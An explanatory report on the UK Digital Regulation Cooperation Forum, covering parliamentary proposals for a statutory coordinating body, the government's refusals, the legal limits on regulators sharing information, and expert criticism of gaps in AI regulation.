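# Assessments of the UK Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum by Parliament and outside experts

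## What the Forum is and the problem it was set up to solve, 2019 to 2021

The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (the Forum, or DRCF) is a voluntary group of four UK regulators that coordinate their work on online services, data and artificial intelligence. Its members are the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the communications regulator Ofcom and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The Forum has no legal powers of its own, so its results depend on what the four agree to do. Parliamentary committees and outside experts have argued about whether voluntary cooperation is enough since a report published sixteen months before the Forum was set up.

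In March 2019 the House of Lords Communications Committee found, in *Regulating in a digital world*, that more than a dozen regulators had some remit over the digital world and that none oversaw the whole of it. An appendix lists thirteen bodies, ranging from Ofcom and the CMA to the Gambling Commission, the British Board of Film Classification and two press regulators. The committee warned that the list was incomplete. Only some of these bodies had statutory powers. The Internet Watch Foundation, which works to remove child sexual abuse images, was the only one that dealt exclusively with the internet.

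The committee criticised this arrangement because regulators' remits overlapped and because there were some harms that no regulator had the remit, power or resources to address. The clearest gap was in online content. Ofcom regulated television and "TV-like" services, but no regulator had a comparable role for what people posted on social media. Damian Tambini, an academic witness, warned that large international companies might play policy-makers off against each other unless competition policy and other kinds of regulation were coordinated.

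### The proposed Digital Authority

The House of Lords Communications Committee proposed a new body, the Digital Authority, to coordinate the existing regulators. It would have ten functions. It would continually review digital regulation and recommend new powers where it found gaps. It would run a centre of expertise for horizon scanning, the systematic search for new technologies and risks before they need a regulatory response. It would keep a pool of expert investigators whom any regulator could consult on a case, and help regulators apply the law in line with the committee's ten principles. It would also brief Parliament and the government on technology, survey public attitudes, raise public awareness, deal with the tech industry, protect human rights and children's rights online, and liaise with regulators abroad.

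The committee wanted the Authority's role to go beyond advice, with power to instruct regulators to address specific problems. If a problem lay outside every regulator's remit, the Authority would tell the government and Parliament that the law needed to change. The chief executives of the relevant regulators would sit on its board alongside independent non-executives, one of whom would chair it. The Authority would answer to a Cabinet Office minister because its work would cut across departments. It would also report every quarter to Parliament, where a new joint committee of both Houses would question it.

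Lord Gordon of Strathblane, a member of the committee, told the Lords on 12 June 2019 that the body had to be strong enough to tell the health service, or even the Treasury, to do something (Parallel Parliament, 2019). The committee did not explain what would happen if a regulator refused an instruction, or how a board that included the regulators' chief executives could be expected to overrule one of them.

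Part of the idea came from the regulators. Elizabeth Denham, then Information Commissioner, had suggested a body to look out for emerging issues and help coordinate regulators. Yih-Choung Teh of Ofcom thought existing cooperation worked but saw "real attractions" in an overarching body that could help with digital skills. In the evidence the committee cited, neither asked for a body that could give regulators orders.

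The government replied in writing on 15 May 2019, according to the UK Parliament's page for *Regulating in a digital world* (2019). It neither accepted nor rejected the proposed Digital Authority. Ministers pointed to work already under way, including a white paper on online harms, the new Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and a review of competition in digital markets, according to the House of Lords Library (2022). They said they were considering how new regulatory functions might overlap with existing ones, and left Parliament to decide on the idea of a joint committee.

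Baroness McIntosh of Hudnall, who also sat on the committee, called this "a bit lukewarm" in the June debate (Parallel Parliament transcript). The minister, Lord Ashton of Hyde, agreed that regulators needed a coordinated approach, but told the House that the government was holding back because serious harms needed attention at once and a completely new regulator was a lot to set up (Parallel Parliament extracts). Lord Gilbert of Panteg, the committee's chairman, feared that the government would fragment the system further if it acted one at a time on several reviews that had each recommended a new regulator.

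### How three regulators formed the Forum

In July 2020, thirteen months after that debate, the CMA, the ICO and Ofcom launched the Forum themselves, without any new law. The DRCF's founding statement, *Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum*, acknowledges that the three already worked together often, in pairs and through wider networks. They wanted closer cooperation because their responsibilities were converging. Ministers were inclined to make Ofcom the regulator for online harms, and Ofcom was also preparing to regulate video-sharing platforms. The ICO had a code before Parliament on how online services should handle children's data. The CMA was leading a taskforce on competition between digital platforms.

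Age checks are an example of the difficulty. Under the video-sharing rules, Ofcom wants platforms to keep harmful material away from children, so a platform has to know which of its users are children. To find out, it will usually collect personal data, which the ICO's rules restrict. A company that complies with one regulator's rules could therefore break the other's.

The four members work under quite different laws. The CMA promotes competition across the whole economy, investigates mergers and protects consumers. The ICO upholds people's rights over their personal data and enforces freedom of information law. Ofcom covers telecoms, broadcasting and on-demand video, and the government's draft Online Safety Bill of 2021 named it as the online safety regulator. The FCA regulates financial firms that serve consumers, including those that run online lending platforms. It joined later than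 the others, first as an observer and then as a full member from 1 April 2021, according to the DRCF's written evidence to the Lords committee that autumn.

The founders set six objectives for the Forum. The first is to make the rules and enforcement of different regulators fit together. The Forum is also meant to inform policy by studying new problems jointly, pool skills, anticipate technological change, promote innovation and exchange practice with regulators abroad. In its first full year, joint teams worked on end-to-end encryption, design standards for safety and privacy, and algorithms. The work on algorithms aimed to give the four regulators a consistent way to audit AI systems. It became more important once the government chose a sectoral approach to AI, which relies on existing regulators rather than a new one.

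The Forum's functions overlap considerably with those listed for the Digital Authority, especially in horizon scanning and shared expertise, but the two differ in authority. The Forum's founders describe it as a non-statutory body that takes no decisions and gives its members no formal advice or direction. If the CMA and the ICO disagree about what a company should do, they can discuss it at the Forum, but each then decides under its own statute. The Forum does not answer to Parliament as a body either. Its members argued in their 2021 evidence that Parliament should hold each regulator to account separately, because the Forum is a meeting place for institutions and "not an institution in itself". They added that an annual workplan and progress report would let outsiders judge the joint work.

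Critics of this arrangement usually ask for a statutory footing, meaning an Act of Parliament that would establish the Forum and set out its powers. Members could not then dissolve or ignore it when cooperation became inconvenient. On its website, the Forum says its voluntary status helps members respond quickly to new technology. Both views can be correct, because a voluntary group can take up or drop a subject without legislation.

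The four regulators fund the DRCF in equal shares, and their chief executives agree its agenda each year. A small core team supports project groups of specialists on loan from the regulators. By the time of the DRCF's *2024/25 Annual Report* the team had 16 people, and Ofcom supplied much of the back-office support. The DRCF had no chief executive for more than a year after it was set up. Ofcom's *Gill Whitehead appointed Chief Executive of Digital Regulators Forum* (2021) announced that Whitehead, who had worked at Google, Channel 4 and the BBC, would start on 15 November 2021. Kate Jones, a specialist in technology governance, succeeded her in 2023. The chair is the chief executive of one of the regulators, whereas the Digital Authority was to have had an independent chair. Sarah Cardell of the CMA signed the DRCF's *2025/26 Workplan* as chair.

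### Why sharing evidence is a legal problem

Regulators can compel companies to hand over confidential documents, but the law limits what they may do with them. Part 9 of the Enterprise Act 2002 generally bars a public authority from disclosing information about a business or an individual that it acquired while exercising its functions under that Act or a list of related laws, including the Competition Act 1998. The exceptions, known as information gateways, allow one regulator to pass information to another for stated purposes. An authority can disclose information with the consent of whoever supplied it, to help carry out its own functions, or to help the recipient carry out functions under laws on a second list.

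For example, the CMA investigated Google's Privacy Sandbox, a plan to replace the cookies that advertisers use to track people across websites. The plan raised a competition question, because it might strengthen Google against rival advertising firms, and a data protection question, because it would change how people's browsing data flowed. If the CMA had obtained internal Google documents about that data, the ICO might have needed them to judge whether the plan complied with privacy law.

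If Ofcom had needed the documents for its work under the Communications Act 2003, the CMA could have shared them under Part 9, because that Act is on the second list. The ICO's functions under data protection law are not on the list, so the CMA would have to get Google's consent, show that disclosure served its own investigation, or use a different statute. It could probably use the Data Protection Act 2018, which provides that in most circumstances no other legal restriction stops an authority from giving the ICO what it needs for its functions. Under a Part 9 gateway, the CMA would also have to leave out anything whose disclosure was against the public interest or might seriously harm Google's legitimate interests, and the recipient could use the material only for the functions that justified the transfer. For the ICO to send documents to the CMA, it would have to pass a separate test of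 lawful authority under the 2018 Act.

Joint work is harder still, because the gateways mostly serve the functions of one named regulator at a time. If all four regulators want to pool what they know about recommendation algorithms before any of them has opened a case, it is much less clear whose function the exchange would serve. Memoranda of understanding, the written agreements on how regulators will work together, do not help with this because they do not change the underlying law.

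The CMA, the ICO and Ofcom set out these rules in a paper to the government in spring 2021. They did not name any investigation that the law had blocked, and the CMA and the ICO were cooperating on the Privacy Sandbox case at the time. Their evidence supports the claim that the rules are patchy and create legal risk more strongly than the claim that the rules had already done much damage.

### What the founders asked for in 2021

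In November 2020 the government asked the Forum's three founders whether cooperation between digital regulators needed further support. Their reply, the DRCF's *Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum* (2021), came out on 4 May 2021 with the subtitle "Embedding coherence and cooperation in the fabric of digital regulators". The founders were confident about the Forum's first workplan, which they thought was the fastest way to get results without new laws. But they conceded "the potential limitations of a voluntary approach" and said that cooperation might need a legislative framework in the long run.

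The DRCF founders first asked for a review of the information gateways. They suggested that Parliament could, at a minimum, add a gateway to the Enterprise Act for cooperation on digital matters, covering the ICO, Ofcom and the CMA's new Digital Markets Unit. A broader gateway would include more regulators, but the founders were wary of this because companies would want to know who might hold their confidential information.

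Their second request was for changes to the regulators' own duties. The law told the CMA to consider consumers, Ofcom to consider consumers and citizens, and the ICO to consider the people whose data a company holds, and the founders feared that these differences could stop a regulator from giving due weight to a concern outside its remit. They offered three options, which Parliament could combine:

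- A shared supplementary duty, such as promoting the interests of consumers and citizens, would give all of them some common ground.
- A duty to consult would oblige a regulator to seek another's views before acting on a matter that concerned both. It would also let the affected companies see that the exchange had taken place.
- A duty to cooperate would cover less formal contact, such as early advice.

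The founders qualified all of this by saying that a regulator's reason for acting should still come from its primary job, and that extra consultation should not slow decisions down. They admitted that "digital matters" would be hard to define in law, so a regulator might need discretion over when to consult, perhaps with an obligation to explain itself when it chose not to. That much discretion would make it easy for a reluctant regulator to avoid consulting.

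They were more tentative about transparency and accountability. They promised annual plans and progress reports, and suggested that regulators might have to publish how they had weighed concerns outside their main remit, as Ofcom already must when its duties conflict in an important case. They also saw merit in letting the government state its strategic priorities for digital services, as it does for telecoms. That would have strengthened accountability to ministers, but they did not propose any new way for Parliament to scrutinise the Forum.

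The three regulators also did not ask for a statutory footing for the Forum. Every legal change they proposed would have imposed duties on individual regulators or removed restrictions on them, and the Forum would have remained voluntary. They opposed a Digital Authority, arguing that it would duplicate scarce expertise, overlook the links between digital and traditional services, and slow decisions by adding another layer. These are fair points about any new body, but the Authority would have had power to instruct all three regulators, and two of them had spoken more favourably of an overarching body two years earlier.

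The paper gives only the positions of the CMA, the ICO and Ofcom, although the FCA had become a full member a month before publication. The omission is a real loss because the FCA was the member that already had duties of the kind the others were asking for. The founders cited the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 as a model. It requires the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, to consult each other when one plans a step that may seriously harm the other's objectives. The duty does not apply where it would conflict with a regulator's own objectives or impose a disproportionate burden. The FCA could have told the government whether the duty had changed any decisions in practice.

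Early outside opinion was favourable. In *Responding to the Digital Regulatory Co-operation Forum programme of work*, Walsh (2021) gave the charity Carnegie UK's view that the Forum brought welcome coherence to overlapping and expanding remits. In July 2021 the government said in a plan for digital regulation that it was assessing the founders' proposals, including the duties to consult and cooperate. It had still not decided that autumn, when the Lords committee that had proposed the Digital Authority returned to the subject. That inquiry led the committee to call for a statutory successor to the Forum, the Digital Regulation Board.

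## The Lords report of December 2021 and the government's refusal

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published its inquiry report, *Digital regulation: joined-up and accountable*, on 13 December 2021. Later references often date it to 2022, because the government replied on 28 March of that year and the Lords debated it on 21 July. The committee called the Forum "a small step in the right direction" but criticised it for having too few members, weak horizon scanning, no reliable way to settle disputes between members and no direct accountability to Parliament.

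### A small group of members

The Forum planned work on children's rights online, but the Children's Commissioner, who has a statutory duty to represent children's interests, was not a member. Professor Andrew Murray of the London School of Economics raised this with the committee. He also thought a body like the Forum should have been able to bring in Public Health England and the NHS in 2020, when sharing health data suddenly became important. He called the existing membership "a small, self-selecting group". His research group feared that the Forum had increased the power of the four regulators while cutting them off from the expertise of others, such as the Gambling Commission and the Advertising Standards Authority.

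Kate Davies of Ofcom replied that expanding too quickly "dilutes your ability to get on and do stuff". The Advertising Standards Authority, for instance, might want to discuss advertising technology but have no interest in the rest of the programme. The Forum had held one round table with other regulators and planned another.

The committee recommended two kinds of membership. Statutory regulators with significant digital interests would become full members, while non-statutory regulators and advisory bodies would take part only on subjects within their remits. This addresses Davies's example, since the Advertising Standards Authority could attend only for advertising. But it does less to address her general worry, because every additional full member would have a say in the whole programme.

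Ministers preferred the round tables. Answering the July debate for the government, Lord Parkinson of Whitley Bay agreed that coordination had to involve more than four regulators, according to Hansard's *Digital Regulation* (2022). He listed seven bodies that had attended the quarterly meetings, including the Bank of England, the Gambling Commission and the Electoral Commission, but not the Children's Commissioner.

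### Scarce skills and plentiful research

The regulators admitted they needed to get better at horizon scanning. They could not match the salaries large technology companies paid, and found cybersecurity specialists especially hard to recruit. Will Hayter of the CMA's Digital Markets Unit said that each regulator could easily have ten people studying a single technology, which would be an irresponsible use of scarce staff. Tabitha Goldstaub, who chaired the government's AI Council, cited forthcoming work by the Alan Turing Institute suggesting that regulators had no shared capacity to deal with AI. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee conceded that the skills shortage might make the Digital Authority it had proposed earlier difficult to achieve in the short term.

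Research was plentiful. Murray said that reports came out "almost daily" and that he could not keep up with them, although it was supposed to be his job. He cited a research centre on digital work at the University of Sussex with £6.5 million of public funding. NCC Group, a cybersecurity company, complained that government departments kept separate spreadsheets of future technologies and often did not share them. It suggested policymakers could follow venture capital investment to see which technologies were growing. The committee therefore asked the Forum to build formal links with universities and industry, which would cost less than repeating their work.

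The Forum had already started on this. Two weeks before the report came out, it announced plans to meet start-ups and academics jointly and to publish its members' research. By July 2022 it had opened an online research portal and begun a series of symposia on subjects such as financial technology and the metaverse. Baroness Stowell of Beeston, who had succeeded Lord Gilbert as the committee's chair, welcomed the change but thought there was more to do. She and the minister described progress in the Forum's activities, but neither gave an example of a risk it had spotted early.

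### Encryption and the power to direct

Benedict Evans, an independent technology analyst, told the committee that digital problems would increasingly fall under two regulators with conflicting objectives. The committee worried that companies would exploit such conflicts. Match Group, an online dating company, wanted the law to give regulators equivalent powers so that a company could not avoid one of them.

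The Forum's members thought they were already dealing with this. Davies said that regulators now discussed overlaps while planning their rules, whereas in the past they had tended to join up rules they had already finished. Hayter cited a joint statement that the CMA and the ICO wrote partly to counter the idea that competition and data protection are naturally in tension.

Dr Elena Abrusci, a lecturer in law at Brunel University London, was less confident. She warned that the Forum "may suffer from a power imbalance between regulators" because it had neither an independent chair nor a procedure for managing trade-offs. The joint statement is evidence that two regulators can agree when their aims are compatible, but it does not address her concern about what happens when they are not. Carnegie UK's *Lords Communications and Digital Committee enquiry into Digital Regulation*, the charity's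 evidence to the inquiry, added that a "lone wolf" in charge of one regulator could make the others less effective. Carnegie suggested that Parliament give regulators reciprocal duties to cooperate whenever it amended the relevant laws.

The committee's example of a conflict was end-to-end encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them. If a messaging company planned to encrypt all its users' messages, including children's, the ICO might support the plan because it would protect personal data from hackers and from the company itself. Ofcom, as the online safety regulator, might object because the company could no longer look for child abuse images or adults grooming children.

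Under the voluntary arrangement, Ofcom and the ICO would discuss their disagreement. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum's *Written evidence (DRG0019)* described a project on encryption in which the members were comparing their objectives and studying what the public and industry expected. They planned to publish the results in early 2022 and outline a coherent approach. Such work might well narrow the disagreement. But if Ofcom still wanted the company to scan messages on users' phones before encrypting them, and the ICO still thought scanning broke data protection law, neither could overrule the other. The company would face contradictory demands until one regulator gave way, a court ruled or Parliament changed the law.

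A Digital Regulation Board with power to direct its members could end the dispute sooner. It might tell Ofcom to ask for other protections, such as limits on strangers contacting children, or tell the ICO to accept scanning with certain safeguards. But unless Parliament also let the Board override the regulators' statutes, it could only choose between options those statutes allowed. If data protection law prohibited the scanning, directing the ICO to accept it would not make it legal. The committee did not say on what grounds the Board would decide, or whether a regulator could appeal.

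### Who answers to Parliament

Stephen Almond of the ICO confirmed that each member was individually accountable even for joint decisions. Parliament could therefore question Ofcom and the ICO separately about encryption, but the Forum itself would not have to explain how the two had reached a compromise or why they had failed to. Murray thought Parliament should also have scrutinised the appointment of the Forum's chief executive.

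The committee found a similar problem in Parliament. Seven permanent select committees dealt with some part of digital regulation, and none could follow a subject across every department and regulator. The Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) Committee, for example, scrutinised one department, but online safety depended on Ofcom's new role, on the CMA making it easier for people to leave unsafe platforms, and on the ICO regulating data. Parliament was also about to give regulators more discretion. Under the draft Online Safety Bill, Ofcom would largely decide what counted as a "proportionate" effort by a platform to protect its users.

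### The recommendations

The committee's main recommendations were:

- Parliament should put the Forum on a statutory footing as the Digital Regulation Board, with power to resolve conflicts by directing its members.
- An independent, non-executive chair should lead the Board and answer to Parliament, and other independent members should join it.
- Regulators in the Forum should have statutory duties to cooperate and to consult each other, and should be able to share powers and regulate jointly.
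- New legislation should allow regulators to share information for joint work.
- More regulators should join, as full or partial members.
- A joint committee of both Houses should oversee digital regulation. It would examine how regulators used their powers, how well the Board coordinated them and how departments worked together, and would recommend changes to regulators' powers.

The committee did not want to merge the regulators, because it feared that a single one would become "unwieldy or unmanageable".

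### The government's reasons

Chris Philp, then the minister for technology, had sounded open to some of this. In the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2021) of 23 November, he called the voluntary Forum the right step for the time being but said that "nothing is set in stone". He also thought that continuing scrutiny by members of both Houses had "quite a lot to recommend it". Four months later the government rejected both the Board and the joint committee.

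The government's most serious objection to the Board, made in its March 2022 response and quoted by the House of Lords Library, was that it would "inappropriately delegate power to manage trade-offs" that ministers and Parliament ought to settle. The government also argued that a body with power to direct regulators might confuse their independence and accountability. The first objection is persuasive in the encryption case, because how much privacy people should give up to protect children is a political question, and an appointed board would have a weak claim to answer it. It has less force for smaller conflicts, such as how much personal data an age check should collect, because Parliament is unlikely to legislate on each one. Baroness Stowell maintained in the debate that a statutory body was needed for "occasional conflicts" and trade-offs, but did not explain why a board should settle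 them instead of elected politicians.

Baroness Stowell had a better answer on accountability. Lord Parkinson said that a Board would confuse responsibilities just when consumers and companies wanted them to be clearer. She pointed out that regulators were increasingly taking decisions together, and argued that a statutory body with an independent chair would give Parliament someone to hold responsible for them. Both had a point, because a Board would make it easier for Parliament to scrutinise joint decisions but might make it harder for a company to tell whether Ofcom or the Board was responsible for an instruction.

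The government also valued the Forum's agility. Lord Parkinson repeated Philp's point that it had worked faster than a statutory body could have, and noted that the Netherlands and Australia had set up comparable groups. Baroness Stowell accepted that flexibility had benefits but wanted the arrangement kept "under constant review". Three regulators set up the Forum quickly, which is good evidence that a new statutory body would have taken longer to create. It is weaker evidence against converting the Forum into a statutory body in 2022, because the members could have continued their projects while Parliament legislated. Almond also thought that voluntary cooperation was faster, but told the committee that its full potential would require "a degree of legislative reform".

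The government argued against the joint committee on the grounds that it would duplicate the work of existing committees. Baroness Stowell replied that none of them covered the whole subject, and that her own had to balance digital regulation with the media and the creative industries. The risk of duplication was real, since a joint committee would have questioned the same regulators as the existing ones. The Lords committee suggested that members of the existing committees might sit on the joint committee, which would have helped to share knowledge but would not have removed the overlap.

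The joint committee on the draft Online Safety Bill wanted a permanent joint committee whose remit would include scrutiny of the Forum, but the Commons DCMS Committee thought existing select committees were better placed to do the job. In March 2022 the government told the DCMS Committee that it would not support "a permanent Joint Committee on Digital Regulation", according to UK Parliament's *Committee calls for clarity on plans for new joint committee*. Its position was still not entirely clear. *MPs urge clarity on ‘costly’ new Online Safety Bill scrutiny* reports that the MPs decided to write to the department because of remarks the Secretary of State, Nadine Dorries, had made in the Commons that morning. She had backed a joint committee to oversee Ofcom's online safety powers the previous November. In July Lord Parkinson was still "open-minded" about extra scrutiny of the online safety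 regime, though not about a committee for digital regulation as a whole.

### What ministers put into law

Lord Parkinson offered narrower legal changes instead of the Board. Ofcom would be able to share information with other regulators for its online safety work, and the CMA and the ICO would each have a duty to consult. He was confident that these measures would give regulators the powers they needed where the new regimes overlapped.

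Under section 393 of the Communications Act 2003, Ofcom may not disclose information it obtained about a business under its legal powers unless the business consents or an exception applies. Breaking this rule is a criminal offence. One exception covers disclosures that help Ofcom carry out its own functions. Another lets Ofcom disclose information to help a "relevant person", such as the CMA, carry out a "relevant function" under a listed law.

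Section 115 of the Online Safety Act 2023, *Disclosure of information*, applied these rules to information that Ofcom obtains under that Act. Ofcom can therefore show the ICO a messaging company's documents if this helps Ofcom's own online safety investigation. That fulfils the minister's promise as he worded it, but the change was modest, because the only new relevant persons were coroners and the procurator fiscal, who investigates deaths in Scotland. The CMA was already on the list, and the *Communications Act 2003 (Disclosure of Information) Order 2014* had added the ICO, the FCA and the Payment Systems Regulator.

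Section 393 would be less help if the ICO wanted the same documents for its own data protection case, because the section lists competition and consumer statutes but no data protection statute. The ICO would have to rely on a function added by order or on the Data Protection Act 2018. The CMA gained more, because the list now includes the part of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 that deals with powerful technology firms, so Ofcom can give the CMA information for that work. None of this creates a general gateway for all four regulators to share information.

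Section 107 of the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*, which came into force on 1 January 2025, requires the CMA in some cases to consult other regulators when it proposes to use its main powers over large digital firms, such as setting rules for their conduct. The CMA must consult Ofcom or the FCA if it considers that they may have overlapping competition powers. It must consult the ICO only if it considers that its proposal is likely to have a "material adverse effect" on the ICO's ability to do its job. Similar tests determine whether it must consult the Bank of England and the Prudential Regulation Authority.

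The CMA might, for example, want a search engine to share users' search data with rivals. Section 107 would require it to consult the ICO if it thought the plan would seriously hinder the ICO's enforcement of data protection law. A plan that the CMA thought only raised some privacy questions would not trigger the duty. Even if the plan met the test, the CMA would not have to consult to the extent that it considered the burden of doing so greater than the benefit.

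The CMA's *Memorandum of understanding* (2024) with the ICO softens this in practice. The CMA agrees to give the ICO enough information to discuss whether the duty applies, but makes the decision itself. It also promises to consider the ICO's views fully, but the memorandum has no legal force. Although the 2024 Act contains a section on information sharing, the two regulators must still follow the restrictions in Part 9 of the Enterprise Act 2002. The FCA also gained the right to recommend that the CMA use its digital markets powers against a particular firm, as the CMA's separate memorandum with the FCA explains.

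**The ICO's duty to consult** took longest. The government put it in the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill of July 2022, withdrew that bill in 2023, and lost the replacement when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election. The duty became law in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The ICO must consult other regulators about how its data protection work may affect growth, innovation and competition, but it chooses whom to consult and when. Because the duty concerns economic effects, it would not clearly oblige the ICO to consult Ofcom about children's safety in encrypted messages.

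The committee therefore got part of what it wanted on consultation and information sharing, but not a general duty to cooperate or powers that regulators could share. The Forum largely met the request for closer links with industry and academia by itself, and responded to the call for wider membership by holding round tables. The CMA's memorandum of December 2024 still describes it as a non-statutory body of four regulators. The government's refusal ended the proposals for the Board, its independent chair and the joint committee. The new duties can require one regulator to consult another before it acts, but they provide no way to settle any remaining disagreement.

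## Criticism of gaps in AI regulation, 2021 to 2024

The government's refusal to create a Digital Regulation Board left the Forum unchanged, but a year later ministers gave regulators much more to coordinate. Their March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, set out a sectoral approach in which existing regulators would apply five shared principles within their own remits, and there would be no new AI regulator. Under these principles, AI should be safe and secure, its workings should be suitably transparent, it should treat people fairly, someone should be accountable for it, and people should be able to challenge harmful decisions and have them corrected.

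Regulators had no legal duty to follow the principles, although ministers said they would consider adding one. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) reported that some regulators had warned they might "lack the statutory basis" to apply the principles. The government planned for its own officials to carry out some "central functions" at first. These were monitoring how well the system worked, assessing risks across the economy, watching for new developments and looking for regulatory gaps.

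Coordination mattered more under this approach because a single AI system can fall under several regulators. A bank that uses AI to analyse mortgage applicants' biometric data has to follow the FCA's rules for lenders, the data protection law that the ICO enforces, and the equality law that the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) oversees. Each regulator would interpret the fairness principle for itself. The FCA and the ICO could agree on an interpretation through the Forum, but the EHRC was not a member and had joined only a single project on fairness. John Edwards, the Information Commissioner, cited a review by Sir Patrick Vallance which found that an AI company might have to deal with up to 30 regulators (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023).

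### The Ada Lovelace Institute's three tests

The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent body that researches how AI and data affect society, called for stronger coordination before the white paper came out. Farmer and Parker (2021), in *Regulate to innovate*, argued that AI systems often straddle regulators' remits or fall into the gaps between them. They wanted more funding for regulators, formal structures for sharing capacity and intelligence, and a central function to oversee statutory AI rules across all sectors. Ministers adopted the idea of central functions in the white paper, but not the statutory rules.

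The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, studied how ready regulators were for AI. In July 2022 it proposed that they develop shared capacity.

In July 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute judged the white paper on coverage (whether the principles would apply across the whole economy), capability (whether regulators and others had the powers and resources to put them into practice) and urgency (whether this would happen before risky AI became entrenched in everyday products). It found problems with all three and made 18 recommendations.

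The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted ministers to rethink a data protection bill that would relax the limits on automated decisions. It also wanted them to explain who would apply the principles where no regulator was clearly responsible.

The Institute's recommendations on capability included a legal duty on regulators to have regard to the principles. It warned that a regulator could satisfy such a duty just by saying it had considered them, so the Institute wanted regulators to report their progress to Parliament against set measures. It also suggested giving regulators a common set of powers, because some could not demand the data or code needed to audit an AI system.

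On urgency, it proposed mandatory reporting by developers of foundation models, general-purpose systems such as GPT-4 on which other companies build products. Many regulators could examine a technology only once someone was selling or using it, so they had difficulty reaching the developers best placed to fix a fault.

### A rejected job applicant

The Institute listed recruitment among the activities that regulators do not monitor comprehensively, even in sectors that have a regulator. For example, a clothing retailer might screen CVs with an AI tool that rejects a well-qualified woman because it marks down anyone who has spent time out of work. Ofcom would have no role, and neither would the FCA, because the retailer is not a financial firm. The CMA protects competition and consumers, but she is not a customer. Only the ICO would have a clear role, because the tool processes her personal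 data.

The ICO could investigate whether the retailer had assessed the tool's risks and told applicants about it. In 2023 data protection law also prohibited most fully automated decisions with serious effects on people, but that rule would not apply if a manager had a real say in the rejection. The ICO would also have to choose this case over others from every part of the economy. Edwards told MPs that when his office allocated resources to one area, they were "not available in another".

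If the woman had been out of work because she was raising children, she might have a discrimination claim under equality law. She would have to take it to an employment tribunal, and would need evidence of how the tool had scored her. If she had been travelling, equality law would probably not help, and she might have to go to court over a breach of data protection law.

The law firm AWO, working for the Ada Lovelace Institute, analysed a similar problem in which an employer uses AI to manage workers' shifts. It thought a regulator was unlikely to prevent the harm and that workers would find it impractical to enforce their rights. AWO was more optimistic about a mortgage applicant whose lender used AI to analyse biometric data. The applicant would struggle to find out what the algorithm had done, but the FCA has strong enforcement powers and the Financial Ombudsman Service settles complaints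 free of charge.

A mortgage applicant is better protected than a job applicant because finance has its own regulator and ombudsman. Coordination between regulators contributes little to this protection. The Forum could help the ICO and the EHRC write joint guidance for recruiters, which might prevent some bad decisions. But cooperation among the Forum's four members will not give the FCA or Ofcom a remit over a retailer's hiring.

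AWO's ratings are one firm's judgements about hypothetical cases, so they do not show how often people fail to get redress. Edwards, however, told MPs that there was "in no sense, a regulatory lacuna" around recent AI developments, because data protection law already applied to them. He also said that his office had looked into concerns about the use of AI by local authorities and the Department for Work and Pensions, and had found adequate human oversight. He was right that the law covers the retailer, but he did not really answer AWO's objection that the ICO and the EHRC did not have enough powers, resources or information to enforce it reliably.

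The Institute proposed an AI ombudsman, which the government could start as a pilot. It would give people a single point of contact, help them resolve complaints, direct them to a regulator if that failed, and tell the government what kinds of harm were occurring. Directing the job applicant to a regulator would not achieve much if no regulator had the remit or resources to help her. The Institute also suggested a "backstop regulator" that could enforce the principles in such cases, which would do more to close the gap.

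### What the Institute said about the Forum

Most of this criticism concerns the whole regulatory system, and the Institute did not blame the Forum for it. Its shorter briefing, also called *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023), made two points about the Forum. The first was that businesses would be able to get advice from a service the ICO and the Forum were piloting, which became the AI and Digital Hub, but there was no equivalent for members of the public who had suffered harm. The second was that the Institute expected central expertise to help regulators with less digital experience and few or no AI specialists more than it would help the Forum's members. If so, the Forum pools expertise among regulators that already have more of it than most.

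The Institute was no less critical in October 2025. Michael Birtwistle, its associate director for law and policy, said that the UK regulated AI "only incidentally and not well", according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2025). He again named recruitment as an area without a regulator, and said that any business could now buy a tool to scan CVs. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 had also made it easier to make automated decisions about people.

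Birtwistle told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that he wanted rules requiring developers to manage risks before their products reached the market, and more money and powers for existing regulators. Neither recommendation depends on changing the Forum, although better-funded members would presumably have more staff to lend to its projects.

### Whether the Forum was up to the task

Diker Vanberg (2023), an academic lawyer at Goldsmiths, University of London, examined the Forum more directly. Her article, *Coordinating digital regulation in the UK*, assessed how far the Forum could achieve its goals of coherence and collaboration between regulators. It came out two days before the white paper and deals with digital regulation in general. Like the Lords committee in 2021, she criticised the Forum's narrow membership, limited horizon scanning, lack of accountability to Parliament and inability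 to settle disputes between members. She added that it had no enforcement powers.

Diker Vanberg also criticised the rules for joining. Only public bodies with statutory powers over digital services can become full members, and all existing members must agree. She preferred a simple majority, which would stop a single regulator from blocking an applicant. She also wanted the Forum to involve charities, academics and digital companies, perhaps as observers. Some of these groups could bring useful expertise, but regulators might speak less freely about a company if its representatives were present.

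Diker Vanberg's boldest proposal was to turn the Forum into a "one-stop shop" with the power to make and enforce decisions. In a case that raised both competition and data protection issues, the Forum would consult the CMA and the ICO and then impose one remedy on the company. This could prevent duplicate investigations and contradictory orders. The change would require Parliament to rewrite the regulators' powers, and she conceded that the regulators would probably resist. As a fallback, she suggested that the Forum act as a mediator, and that its members have statutory duties to cooperate, consult each other and share information.

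Diker Vanberg relied mainly on official documents, evidence to Parliament and other researchers' work. She described possible problems, such as the ICO refusing to share information with the CMA, but gave no examples of them happening. Her main UK case was the CMA's investigation of Google's Privacy Sandbox, which she considered a success for cooperation. The article therefore makes a better case that the Forum could not resolve a serious dispute than that such disputes were common. She called the Forum a step in the right direction and thought it was too early to judge its success, and that doing so might take five to ten years.

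### The Commons committee questions the Forum

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee began an inquiry into the governance of AI in October 2022. In an interim report in August 2023, it recommended a gap analysis to check whether regulators had the powers they needed to apply the white paper's principles. On 25 October 2023 it questioned the Forum's chief executive, Kate Jones, and senior figures from all four members.

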